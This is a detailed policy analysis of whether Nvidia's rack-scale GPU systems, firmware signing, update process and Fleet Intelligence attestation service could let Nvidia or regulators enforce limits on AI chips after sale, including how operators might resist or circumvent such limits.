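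The evidence is mixed on whether switch trays could stop the GPUs altogether, as a regulator might want. According to Nvidia, a GPU that the controller finds but doesn't add to a partition can't run any work until the administrator assigns it to one. But after a switch failure, administrators can still run jobs on single GPUs, which suggests that the chips don't physically need the switches to calculate. If so, a complete stop would have to rely on a check in the GPU's driver or firmware, and Nvidia could add such a check to an HGX board too.

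### Whether racks are harder to divert or take apart

A complete rack seems harder to divert than an eight-GPU server. It needs about 120 kW and a supply of coolant, while the eight GPUs in a Blackwell server use roughly 8 to 11 kW. A smuggler would have to find a data center that could run the rack, and even fewer sites could run a Vera Rubin rack.

But someone could move a single compute tray instead of the whole rack. Each tray is a complete four-GPU computer, with its own processors, storage, network cards and operating system. It still needs liquid cooling and the right power supply, but on a much smaller scale. Vera Rubin trays are also easier to remove. StorageReview, a publication about data center hardware, reports that they plug into the rack with only two coolant hoses to connect by hand, and that assembly and servicing are 18 times faster than before.

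A tray is less useful outside its rack because its four GPUs need the rack's switch trays to exchange data over NVLink, even with each other. Lenovo, for example, tells owners of its GB300 racks that a bad connection between GPUs in one tray may indicate a fault in a switch tray or a cable cartridge. An HGX baseboard has its own switches, so a diverted eight-GPU server keeps all of its NVLink connections.

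| What someone has | What still works | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An eight-GPU HGX server | All eight GPUs, joined by NVLink | Nothing |
| One compute tray | Four separate GPUs and the external network | NVLink |
| A rack without some of its compute trays | The remaining GPUs, joined by NVLink | The GPUs in the missing trays |
| A GB200 rack with a failed switch tray | Up to 72 separate GPUs and the external network | NVLink throughout the rack |
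| A switch tray | Its own processor and BMC | Any GPUs to connect |

The third row weakens the case for racks, because an operator could sell a few compute trays and keep using the rest. The controller would mark the missing GPUs as disconnected, but only in the operator's own records. If a tray went into another rack, it would report that rack's serial number, which could help an inspector who had access to it.

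The fourth row shows how much a GB200 rack depends on its switches. If a single switch tray fails, every GPU in the rack loses NVLink. A Vera Rubin rack tolerates switch failures better, and operators can service a switch tray while the rack keeps running.

The rack therefore makes diversion less rewarding, but does less to make it difficult. Stolen or smuggled compute trays would suit buyers who want to run small models or many independent jobs, but a buyer who wanted a 72-GPU machine would also need the switch trays, the cable cartridges and Nvidia's switch software.

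### What the operator still controls

The operator still supplies the building's power and cooling and can shut down the rack at any time. Some operators have built their own tools to manage a rack's power and cooling. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, uses one called Racky for each of its Vera Rubin racks.

The operator also chooses the external network, which would carry the extra traffic if Nvidia limited the size of NVLink groups. CoreWeave offers two kinds of Nvidia network, but Chu and colleagues expect Meta to connect its Vera Rubin racks with switches based on Broadcom's chips. Nvidia's switch software couldn't restrict traffic between racks connected that way.

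The cluster scheduler, which assigns jobs to GPUs, also belongs to the operator. Common examples are Slurm and Kubernetes. Nvidia labels each GPU with its rack and partition, and the scheduler can use these labels to keep a job within one NVLink group. An operator could therefore adapt to smaller groups without much new software. The scheduler also has information that the switch trays lack, such as which customer submitted a job and how many racks the job uses.

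The operator also holds the administrator accounts on the switch trays and, as with the HMC, runs the management network that connects to them. It chooses which version of NVOS to install and can use its own security certificates for the controller.

### The four tests

The switch trays do better than the HMC on some of the four tests and no better on others:

| Test | HMC on an HGX baseboard | Switch trays in an NVL72 |
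|---|---|---|
| Can it measure or restrict the GPUs? | It can read their power use and probably limit it | They can monitor NVLink connections and limit which GPUs use them together |
| Does Nvidia decide what code it runs? | Yes | Yes |
| Can new code reach it after sale? | Yes, if the operator installs it | Yes, if the operator installs it |
| Is the operator unable to do without it? | Probably not | Yes for jobs that need NVLink, no for other jobs |

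On the first test, a limit on group size is better targeted than a power limit. It would mostly affect large models, which are the usual concern of AI regulation, and would not affect small jobs. It would still apply to every large job, whatever its purpose, because the switches carry data without interpreting it.

The results on the second test are similar, but Nvidia controls more of the path in a rack. A limit in NVOS would be entirely in Nvidia's code, so Dell or Cisco wouldn't have to add matching host BMC software, as they might for a new HMC feature.

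Both are weakest on the third test, because the operator can stay on an old version. Nvidia requires operators to update the switch chips' firmware through NVOS, so they have the same kind of reason to accept a new NVOS release as they do to accept the combined package for the GPU tray.

The rack and the baseboard differ most on the fourth test. An operator loses little by blocking the connection to the HMC, but removing the switch trays would turn a 72-GPU machine into 72 separate GPUs. This gives Nvidia more leverage over operators who run the largest models. The proposed US Chip Security Act, which concerns the diversion of exported AI chips, wouldn't use that leverage because it excludes switch chips.

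## How server design moved from server makers to Nvidia

Nvidia supplies the software in an NVL72's switch trays, no matter who builds the rest of the rack. It has also taken over much of the compute tray design that server makers and the largest cloud companies once did themselves. Taking over this design work helps Nvidia enforce rules only if it changes whose code runs in the machine or makes parts harder for an operator to replace.

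### Integration levels

Manufacturers use numbered integration levels to describe how complete a product is when it leaves a factory:

| Level | What leaves the factory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A circuit board with its chips in place | The main board of a compute tray |
| 7 to 8 | A partly assembled server | The GB200's main board, by some counts |
| 10 | A complete server or compute tray | The trays reported for Vera Rubin |
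| 11 | A rack with its trays installed | An NVL72 |

Companies and analysts apply the numbers loosely. Tom's Hardware puts the GB200's main board at Level 7 to 8, while Chu and colleagues classify making the same board as Level 6. The board comes with its processors already attached, which may explain the higher number.

The levels also describe only the hardware. Two Level 10 trays could be identical except that one runs Nvidia's host BMC firmware and the other runs a cloud company's.

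### From boards to nearly complete trays

In a conventional eight-GPU server, the server maker's host board usually carries Intel or AMD processors. The GB200 has no separate host board, because Nvidia's main board, the Bianca, carries one of Nvidia's own Grace CPUs alongside two GPUs. A standard compute tray contains two Biancas. Many companies bought these boards from Nvidia and built trays around them for their own customers, according to Chu and colleagues.

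Server makers therefore lost their most important design job with the GB200, a generation before the reports of Level 10 trays. They and the large cloud companies still designed the front half of the tray, which holds the networking, storage, power and management parts. Even for the later GB300, the large cloud companies' versions of this half differed greatly from one another.

Vera Rubin leaves less room for such differences. Its main board, the Strata, again carries two GPUs and a CPU, but Nvidia has replaced the tray's internal cables with a midplane, an upright circuit board across the middle of the tray. The Strata boards plug into one side and the front modules into the other, so Nvidia's layout determines the size and position of every module, including those that cloud companies design themselves.

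Nvidia had ordinary engineering reasons for this design. Workers often damaged the GB200's cables during assembly, and the denser new tray had little room for cables. Jensen Huang, a founder of Nvidia, said in January 2026 that the change cut the assembly time of a tray from two hours to five minutes. Nvidia's greater control over the tray could be a side effect.

Nvidia has also taken over some of the purchasing. It buys the memory for the Vera CPUs, whereas the companies that assemble AMD's competing rack buy part of that rack's memory themselves.

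### The reports of Level 10 trays

The unofficial J.P. Morgan note about complete trays dates from November 2025, and Tom's Hardware found it through a social media account. According to the note, Nvidia would deliver Vera Rubin trays with the processors, memory, network cards, power hardware and cooling already installed. Server makers would handle only the rack, its power and cooling, the final tests, and their own management software.

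An analyst raised the same idea on an earnings call held by Wistron, a Taiwanese manufacturer that builds servers for other companies. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025), Wistron replied that it was still doing the work and that the new arrangement had no major impact on it.

Wistron's reply is weak evidence against the note. Tom's Hardware expected Nvidia to hire Wistron, among other companies, to build the trays, so Wistron's factories could stay just as busy if Nvidia took over the design and the orders. A server maker that lost tray work to Wistron might have answered differently.

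Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*, from May 2026, says the trays could account for about 90% of a server's cost. The same journalist had written the previous November that they "probably" did, and TrendForce took the figure from that earlier article, so all three reports rely on one journalist's estimate. The figure is also weak evidence of Nvidia's control over server design, because much of the cost is for GPUs, which Nvidia supplied anyway.

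The February 2026 analysis by Chu and colleagues supports a weaker version of the claim. It found that only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron could assemble Vera Rubin trays with automated equipment. Smaller server makers could either assemble the modules by hand or have one of those three companies build their trays. If some server makers still assemble trays themselves, Nvidia isn't delivering every tray complete, but the parts and layout are mostly Nvidia's whoever does the assembly.

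Wang's *Vera Rubin compute tray design unfinalized as Nvidia pushes supply diversification* reported in March 2026 that the design was still not final and that Nvidia was seeking more suppliers.

### What has shipped

Early in 2026, Nvidia sent out samples of Vera Rubin. Some partners received individual parts and others whole racks, according to Tom's Hardware, which still called the Level 10 trays a market rumor. On May 31, Nvidia (2026) announced that Vera Rubin was ramping into full production and that production shipments would begin in the fall. It said Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and more than 20 other companies were producing Vera Rubin systems or the storage and software for them.

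Nvidia had already delivered some Vera Rubin systems to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others by July, according to the Taiwanese trade report *NVIDIA展示Vera Rubin部署進展 自研Vera CPU正面迎戰英特爾與超微* (DIGITIMES, 2026). Foxconn had shipped its first Vera Rubin racks to Microsoft by August, according to *Vera Rubin第四季出貨 進補台廠9檔*, from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網.

The rack is now a large business. In its results for the quarter ending October 25, Nvidia confirmed that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put the platform's first-quarter revenue at $20 billion. In May, Tom's Hardware's source quoted $5 million to $7 million per rack. At those prices, $20 billion would buy about 2,900 to 4,000 racks. The true number could be quite different, because Nvidia doesn't receive the full price of a rack that a server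 maker sells, and the $20 billion may include other Vera Rubin products.

None of this shows how complete the trays were when Nvidia sold them. A rack that Foxconn ships to Microsoft looks the same whether Foxconn bought boards from Nvidia or built finished trays on Nvidia's orders. Server makers also still sell the racks under their own names. ASUS, for example, planned to ship more of its Vera Rubin rack, the AI POD XA VR721-E3, in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026).

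The racks have shipped, and Nvidia designed most of what is in the trays. It is still unconfirmed whether Nvidia sells the trays as Level 10 products.

### Design, assembly, firmware and administration

The dispute over Level 10 trays is mainly about who assembles and sells them. For enforcement, it matters more who writes the firmware and who administers the machine:

| | Eight-GPU HGX server | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
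|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs it | Nvidia the baseboard, the server maker the rest | Nvidia the main boards and switch trays, server makers and cloud companies much of the rest | Nvidia nearly all of it, with a few modules open to cloud companies |
| Who assembles it | Server makers | Mainly Wistron and Foxconn for the boards, many companies for the trays | Mainly Wistron and Foxconn for the boards, and Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and some smaller companies for the trays |
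| Who writes the management firmware | Nvidia for the HMC, the server maker for the host BMC | Nvidia for the HMC and switch trays, the server maker or cloud company for the host BMC | Probably the same as for the GB200 |
| Who administers it | Operator | Operator | Operator |

Design has moved to Nvidia more than anything else has, though Nvidia publishes much of it. In 2024 it gave its GB200 rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project so that members could base their own hardware on them (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia contributes Blackwell platform design to the Open Compute Project*). It did the same with key Vera Rubin designs in October 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories*). Nvidia argues that these standards let its partners mix and match modules.

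The published designs make it easier to build a compatible tray or replace a module. They don't include the private keys that sign GPU firmware, so a company that built its own tray from them would still need Nvidia's firmware to run the GPUs.

Nvidia still relies on contractors to assemble its systems. In July 2026, Wistron opened a plant in Fort Worth, Texas, to assemble and test Nvidia's AI systems, as TechNews' *緯創、NVIDIA 啟動德州 AI 超級電腦工廠，黃仁勳* (2026) reports. If Nvidia places the orders, it could have a contractor install particular firmware before a tray leaves the factory. That would help with new machines but not with trays already in use.

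Nvidia has taken over only a little of the server makers' work on management firmware. The clearest addition to Nvidia's share is the software in the switch trays, since it already wrote the HMC's. Even in the J.P. Morgan note, which describes the largest transfer of work to Nvidia, the server makers remain responsible for the host BMC's software. Nvidia also supplies the main processor in an NVL72, which may give it more influence over the firmware that starts the operating system.

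Operators still administer the servers. Nvidia now offers more of the tools for this, including an open-source rack management program it released in October 2026. Operators can decline to use the program, or inspect and change its code.

### What the largest cloud companies kept

The best-documented case of a large customer changing Nvidia's design is Meta's GB200 system, Catalina. It spreads one group of 72 GPUs over two racks, each with 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, according to Wccftech's *Meta’s Catalina Pod AI System Couples NVIDIA’s Blackwell GB200 NVL72*. Each compute tray therefore holds two GPUs instead of the usual four. At Hot Chips, a chip industry conference, Meta employees Arnold and Bowman (2025) presented the custom boards that Meta designed for Catalina.

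Meta (2024) also uses its own rack design, which can supply up to 140 kW, and its own Wedge 400 network switch. A separate rack management controller helps manage liquid-cooling hazards such as leaks. Meta's summary for the OCP APAC Summit (2025) describes the approach as industry solutions with "targeted customizations", chosen to deploy the system quickly.

Meta has maintained its own version of OpenBMC since it developed its first Wedge switch, so it probably uses its own firmware for Catalina's host BMCs too. Nvidia's HMC probably remains beneath it. The GB200 has an HMC, as the 2025 vulnerability notice shows, and Meta would have to replace much of Nvidia's management software to do without it. But Meta uses custom boards, so this is less certain than it would be for a standard tray.

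The GPUs and NVLink switches are clearer places to enforce rules. Even if Meta uses its own rack, power system and host BMC, the GPUs still run firmware that Nvidia signed. Meta's Catalina rack depends on NVLink switches to connect its 72 GPUs, so a limit in Nvidia's switch software could affect Meta as much as it would a company that bought a standard rack.

The evidence for the other three large cloud companies is less direct:

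| Company | What it changes or controls | Does Nvidia's HMC remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | It has its own BMC software, which includes a tool for Nvidia's NSM messages | Unclear, though the tool suggests that Google's software works with Nvidia's management firmware |
| Microsoft | One of its engineers helped explain how a host BMC can present a GPU board's separate controller | Probably, if its racks follow that arrangement |
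| Amazon | It has a version of the Vera Rubin rack for its own Nitro network hardware | Unclear, because changing the network cards doesn't require removing the HMC |

Vera Rubin could change these answers, because its HMC may be on a module that cloud companies can redesign, which might let them leave the HMC out. They couldn't leave out the GPUs' own firmware.

Large customers can also influence Nvidia's plans. Nvidia dropped a stopgap rack for its next generation, Rubin Ultra, after customers objected, according to SemiAnalysis, as cited in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026). Customers who can stop a product could probably also resist a restriction they disliked, unless a law required it.

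### How much control three kinds of buyer have lost

Large cloud companies have lost the most freedom to design their own hardware. They could once design the host board and cooling of an eight-GPU server, but now they mainly choose the rack, the external network and a few modules. They can still write the host BMC's firmware, though they never wrote the GPUs' firmware. TrendForce cites a Taiwanese newspaper's view that the standard trays may push cloud companies that want more customization toward specialized AI chips, which several of them already design.

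Smaller cloud providers had less design freedom to lose, but their machines may run more of Nvidia's code than those of the largest operators. Chu and colleagues expect CoreWeave and smaller providers to keep the BlueField-4 card that most large cloud companies will replace. The card can manage the eight other Nvidia network cards in a Vera Rubin tray. Nvidia could therefore add a control on traffic between racks to the card's software. The control would apply to these providers but not to most of the largest operators.

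Such a provider could write its own host BMC firmware, though this takes expertise and the hardware maker's help. *Leaping Ahead with OpenBMC* (Truong and Weiss, 2021) describes how Equinix, a data center company that rented out servers, did this for an ordinary server board. Equinix needed firmware fixes more often than the six to 12 months server makers took to release them. It began working with OpenBMC about 18 months before the article appeared, and relied on the board's maker, ASRock Rack, for support. An NVL72 compute tray is much more complex, and the GPU part would still run Nvidia's firmware.

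An enterprise that buys from Dell or Supermicro has lost almost no direct control, because it rarely designed servers or wrote their firmware. It still administers its machines through the server maker's tools. Supermicro, for example, sells Vera Rubin systems with its own management software and cooling equipment, and installs them. The enterprise does depend more on Nvidia than before, mainly because its server maker depends more on Nvidia.

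Such a buyer can also avoid the rack by choosing one of Nvidia's eight-GPU Vera Rubin systems, which are much like the HGX servers it already runs. These systems were due to enter mass production in the second half of 2026, along with the NVL72, according to DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA藍圖曝AI轉向整機櫃 Rubin Ultra、Groq 3 LPX-Next 2H27接棒* (2026).

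## Firmware updates as a way to add controls after sale

Nvidia writes the firmware for the HMC, the GPUs and the NVLink switches, so an update is the obvious way for it to add a control to hardware already in use. But the operator decides whether and when to install the update.

### From Nvidia's build to a running machine

Nvidia's guides describe much the same process for its eight-GPU systems and its racks:

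| Step | Who does it | Does it need the operator's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build the firmware, sign it and put it in a package | Nvidia | No |
| 2. Publish the package | Nvidia or the server maker | No |
| 3. Download the package | Operator | Yes |
| 4. Stop the work on the GPUs and log in to the host BMC | Operator | Yes |
| 5. Confirm the update and upload the package | Operator | Yes |
| 6. Check the signature | The chip or its root of trust | No |
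| 7. Write the new firmware to the board | The management controllers | No |
| 8. Turn the power off and on to start the new version | Operator | Yes |

A rack needs several firmware packages. Nvidia lists ten files for release 1.3 of the DGX GB200 firmware, including separate ones for the host BMC, the HMC and the switches' NVOS. An operator could therefore install the HMC package and skip a new version of NVOS that limited the size of NVLink groups. The operator has less choice within a package. A sample in Nvidia's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* shows one file updating the HMC, both CPUs and all four GPUs.

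The same guide describes a dry run that the operator can do first, which lists every component the package would change. The list gives only version numbers, so the operator would see that the GPU firmware was about to change but not that the new version contained a restriction.

Operators have good reasons to delay firmware updates even if they don't object to the contents. Installation is quick, but the machine can't do other work meanwhile. Updating the GPU tray of a DGX H100 or H200 from the previous version takes about 12.5 minutes, according to Nvidia's *Version 25.10.1*. Nvidia also warns DGX B200 owners that a heavy workload during an update can leave a component unusable. After an update to the B200's roots of trust, someone has to cut the power to the whole server, by unplugging every power supply or using a remotely controlled power strip.

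Large operators automate these steps. Nvidia's update tool can work through a list of servers and has an option to skip the confirmation prompt. An operator that automatically installs each new release has in effect consented in advance, and a new control could reach thousands of its machines before anyone there noticed. But the operator built that automation and can turn it off.

Server makers add their own steps to firmware updates. On Dell's PowerEdge XE8640, an update to the H100's root of trust can fail because Secure Boot blocks the installer from reaching the hardware. Dell's *PowerEdge XE8640 GPU ERoT 업데이트 실패* tells the owner to turn Secure Boot off, install the update and turn Secure Boot back on. Nvidia couldn't complete such an update without the owner's active help.

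### Firmware that comes with the driver

Some GPU firmware instead comes from the driver each time the GPU starts. The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how the driver gives the GPU's security processor the location of a firmware image, along with a fingerprint, a public key and a signature. The security processor starts the image only if the signature is valid.

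A control in this firmware could reach a GPU through an ordinary driver update, with no change to the GPU tray. This may be a better route for Nvidia, because operators often need new drivers to run new AI software. But an operator that reinstalled the old driver would also restore the old firmware, unless the GPU could reject old versions.

### A veto over what runs

The signing key gives Nvidia a veto over the firmware that runs on its GPUs. If Nvidia added a restriction to that firmware, an operator, server maker or government that wanted to run different code would have to persuade Nvidia to sign it, steal the key or find a flaw in the signature check.

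But old firmware keeps its valid signature after Nvidia releases a newer version. Suppose an operator runs version 10 and Nvidia releases version 11, which limits GPUs that have no license. Version 10 would still pass the signature check every time the machine starts, so Nvidia would need another way to move the operator to version 11. For example, version 10 could already contain an expiry date, though Nvidia's guides don't describe one. A machine sold without an expiry date can get one only through an update that the operator agrees to install.

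Nvidia could also invalidate the old signature by revoking the key behind it, and version 10 would then no longer start. Its switch trays have this function. In a sample from Nvidia's manual for the trays' BMC, one root of trust lists seven signing keys as allowed and 57 as revoked. However, the manual shows the revocation command in the BMC's Redfish interface, which the operator controls, so Nvidia would have to send a revocation through the operator's network or inside another update.

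An operator may even be able to make its switches reject new Nvidia firmware that the operator hasn't approved. The manual's sample output includes commands named CAKInstall and DOTTokenInstall. These names match the terms of Device Ownership Transfer, an industry scheme in which the owner of a device installs its own key, and the device then checks the owner's approval as well as the manufacturer's signature. The manual doesn't explain the commands, so this reading is uncertain.

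Nvidia also has ways to make exceptions for testing. Its guides mention both debug-signed and production-signed firmware, and its *Operational Security Requirements* describes debug tokens that operators can use on a compute tray and must remove afterward. The guide doesn't explain what a token unlocks. If tokens relax the normal checks, Nvidia would have to be careful about who received them, because holders could use them to get around the controls.

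### Version checks and the way back

An operator that discovers a restriction in a firmware update can go back to the older version on the DGX B300. By default, the system installs firmware only if it is newer than the current version, which protects against accidental downgrades. But Nvidia documents a setting called ForceUpdate that overrides this rule. An administrator can turn it on, install the older package and turn it off again.

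Some components also keep two copies of their firmware. After the new version has started successfully, the administrator tells the controller to copy it over the old one. Until then, the old version stays on the device.

The hardware roots of trust in Nvidia's switch trays can provide a stricter check. They store a minimum security version, which the manual defines as the lowest version that anyone can install. This number is separate from the ordinary version number, so Nvidia can release updates without raising it, then raise it when an old version has a serious flaw. The manual's sample shows a minimum of 1 and includes a command to increase it. An update might also raise the minimum automatically, but the manual doesn't describe this.

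The strictest design stores the minimum version in fuses, tiny parts of a chip that software can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* explains how Jetson, its line of small computers for robots and other devices, uses fuses to reject older software. Nvidia therefore has the technique, but the public guides are less clear about whether the GPUs on an HGX baseboard have an equivalent.

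Nvidia would therefore first release firmware that contained the control, then wait for operators to install it, and only then raise the minimum version. After that, operators shouldn't be able to use ForceUpdate to reinstall the older firmware, because the root of trust would reject it whatever the BMC requested. But rollback protection can't make operators install the control, and an operator that never installed the first version would still have the old minimum.

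Long delays make it harder to catch up. A DGX B200 with GPU firmware from before a certain version has to install an intermediate release before the latest one, because the older data format is incompatible. The extra step inconveniences operators that want to update, but it doesn't pressure others to do so.

### What could make operators accept a restriction

Most operators install updates because they need something that comes with them. An isolated site, with no connection to the internet and perhaps no relationship with Nvidia, needs much less:

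| Reason to install | What the operator risks by refusing | How an isolated site could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Security fixes | Attackers could use known flaws | Keep outsiders off its networks and accept the remaining risk |
| Support contract | Nvidia or the server maker might not help with faults | Repair machines itself and keep spare parts |
| Driver compatibility | New AI software might not run | Keep using the software that already works |
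| Attestation required by customers | Customers might take their work elsewhere | Run its own work, or serve customers who don't ask |
| Legal duty | Penalties or loss of future supplies | Operate outside the law's reach or hide the machines |

Security fixes are the strongest everyday pressure to install firmware updates, and public authorities add to it. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) passed on the news of Nvidia's fix for the Hopper HMC a day after the flaw became public. Nvidia already combines security fixes with other changes. One host BMC release for the DGX H100 and H200 included security enhancements and new web interface features, and it turned off an older login method after a factory reset. Nvidia could include a restriction in a similar release.

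Operators might accept a firmware update that openly added a restriction if a law required it. Adding one secretly could backfire, because operators that suspected a hidden limit might postpone all updates until they had examined them, leaving real flaws unfixed for longer.

Support contracts also make ordinary customers more likely to update. Nvidia distributes DGX firmware through its enterprise support portal, and the update tool in its management software for GB200 racks requires a license. But a customer who bought from a smuggler may have no contract or portal account, and so may be unable to get an update even if it wants one. The machines that a regulator enforcing export controls would most like to reach are therefore among the least likely to receive new firmware.

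Driver compatibility probably puts less pressure on owners to update firmware than it first appears. For release 1.3.2 of the GB200 rack's software, Nvidia lists the GPU driver and version of CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, that it tested with the HMC package, but other combinations may still work. A cloud provider has to keep up with what its customers want to run, but a site with one purpose can leave its software unchanged for years, though it would give up speed improvements and support for new models. With enough skilled engineers, it could also adapt selected AI software to its old drivers.

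Attestation would let customers refuse to use machines with old firmware. This would put pressure on commercial cloud providers to install updates, because outdated machines would be less valuable. A site that trains models for its own use wouldn't face this pressure, because it has no outside customers.

A legal duty could fall on the operator, the seller or Nvidia, and each choice would create different incentives. A duty on the operator works best where inspectors can visit or the operator has other business to lose. If the site is hidden abroad, Nvidia or a government could threaten to withhold new chips, but the site's owner may already be unable to buy them legally.

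Each of these refusals has drawbacks, and a site that combined them all would slowly fall behind. But firmware updates put the most pressure on large commercial operators, which are also the easiest to regulate by other means. Controls on diverted hardware would usually have to be in place before the machine left the legal supply chain.

### The cryptocurrency mining limiter

Nvidia has used firmware and drivers to restrict GPUs before. In February 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying large numbers of gaming GPUs, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its Ethereum mining speed. The driver checked for signs of the mining algorithm, and Nvidia said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop people from removing the limit.

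A few weeks later, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit in some setups. It withdrew the driver from its website, but owners of the first RTX 3060 cards could keep using copies they already had. Later RTX 3060 cards needed a newer driver. In May 2021, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, and said the change wouldn't affect cards people had already bought.

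Miners kept looking for ways around the limiter, and by August 2021 mining software could recover about 70% of full speed. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released a program that recovered all of it on most of the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which removed the limiter's purpose, and Nvidia reportedly dropped the limit in a driver released in October.

In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and demanded that the company remove the limiter. The group leaked two of Nvidia's expired certificates for signing Windows software, and other criminals used them to sign malware. Those certificates weren't the keys for GPU firmware, but the theft shows why a company that could restrict AI hardware worldwide would have to protect its signing keys from people with a strong motive to steal them.

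The case is good evidence that Nvidia can sell GPUs that slow down for one kind of work, and that a limit can hinder users for more than a year even if it eventually fails. It is poor evidence for adding limits after sale, because Nvidia deliberately left the cards it had already sold unrestricted. Ethereum mining was also an easy target because every miner ran the same algorithm, whereas AI developers change their programs constantly and could disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one. A limit on all unlicensed use would remove the need to identify forbidden jobs, but it would require a reliable way to deliver licenses to honest operators.

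### CVE-2025-23337 and the record of these controllers

A control added through a firmware update still has to withstand tampering by the machine's operator. Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025), published September 16, describes CVE-2025-23337, a flaw that could give a host BMC administrator administrator-level access to the HMC on GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. Nvidia released an update to fix it and told users to install it.

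Nvidia scored the vulnerability's severity at 6.7 out of 10, or medium, according to the public record in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. The record lists GB200 version 1.2, GB300 version 0.8 and B300 version 0.6 as affected. The GB300 entry is labelled "dev drop", so some of the affected firmware was probably an early release for developers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found no known exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total in an assessment included in the record. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* also reported no attacks when it covered that month's fixes.

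GCVE (2025) gives the earlier flaw on eight-GPU Hopper boards a higher score of 8.1, which counts as high, and records that Nvidia found it internally. Nvidia fixed it in version 1.6.0 of the HGX firmware, according to heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable*.

Both scores assume an outside attacker, who has to take over the host BMC before attacking the HMC. This requirement makes the flaws less serious for a normal data center. For enforcement, the flaws were worse than their scores suggest, because the attacker may be the operator, who already administers the host BMC.

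Like any other update, the fixes depend on the operator to install them, and nothing in the update process could make it do so. A normal operator installs them to keep attackers out. An operator that wanted to tamper with the HMC could leave the flaw in place, or use ForceUpdate to try to return to a vulnerable version. Only a minimum version enforced by the hardware could reliably stop it from going back.

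The other controllers have also had flaws. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used version of AMI's host BMC firmware. Nvidia's security researchers wrote working exploits for nine attacks, and AMI has since fixed the problems. More recently, Cybersecurity Help's *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks in nVidia B300* (2026) described a low-severity flaw in a microcontroller of the B300. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists the switches' software, NVOS for the GB300, among the products that needed security updates from Nvidia that month.

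The number of published flaws is a poor measure of security, because companies that look harder find more of them. Nvidia's willingness to test and fix its controllers is a good sign. But the flaws found so far make it unlikely that any version of this software is free of them, and a determined operator needs only one flaw that it can exploit on its own machines.

### Why the operator has the advantage

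Engineers designed these controllers to help the operator run the machine and to keep outsiders away. Both jobs require trusting the operator. Nvidia's researchers, for example, advise companies to put BMCs on isolated networks and never expose them to the internet, which is sound advice but also keeps regulators out.

The operator can also erase much of what the HMC stores. *Operational Security Requirements* gives the commands for resetting the HMC's writable files and wiping its storage, which operators need for cleaning up after a debug session. If a control kept a usage log or a license there, the same commands might delete it. Nvidia could write the control to slow the GPUs whenever the license was missing, but then a routine factory reset could also slow an honest operator's machine until the license was replaced.

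The operator also has more time and better physical access than an outside attacker, who has to work quickly and avoid detection. The operator can take one tray out of service and study it for months. Damaging the tray would lose it four GPUs out of perhaps thousands, but if it succeeds, it may be able to repeat the method on every tray with the same firmware.

A control in the GPU's own firmware would avoid some of these problems, because the operator couldn't change it through access to the HMC alone. To survive a wipe of the controllers, it would need to keep its license records somewhere inside the GPU that the operator couldn't erase or restore from an old copy. An update can use such storage only if Nvidia built it into the chip before the sale.

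## Nvidia's monitoring and attestation service

Nvidia already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects data from GPUs after sale and checks their firmware. It relies on an agent, a small program that the customer installs in the server's ordinary operating system, and doesn't use the HMC.

### From opt-in tool to requirement

Nvidia announced the software, which it also called GPU Health, in December 2025 as an optional way for data center operators to monitor the health of their GPUs. The software attracted political interest because it could help find smuggled chips. In spring 2025, Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill on chip location checks, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a way to estimate which country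 a chip was in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* called the software a possible deterrent to smuggling but noted that customers had to opt in.

Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. Owners, operators and renters of Nvidia's data center GPUs can request access. The service is free and supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

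The service is no longer optional for some customers. On November 6, 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls. At the time of the announcement, the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the wider compliance program is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition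 to tighter controls.

### What the agent collects

The agent sends three kinds of data to Nvidia's cloud, at intervals that the operator can change:

| Data | Examples | Default interval |
|---|---|---|
| Health and performance | Power, temperature, utilization, memory use, errors, NVLink and network activity | 1 minute |
| Inventory | The machine's hardware and software versions | 1 hour |
| Attestation | Signed measurements of the GPU's firmware | 24 hours |

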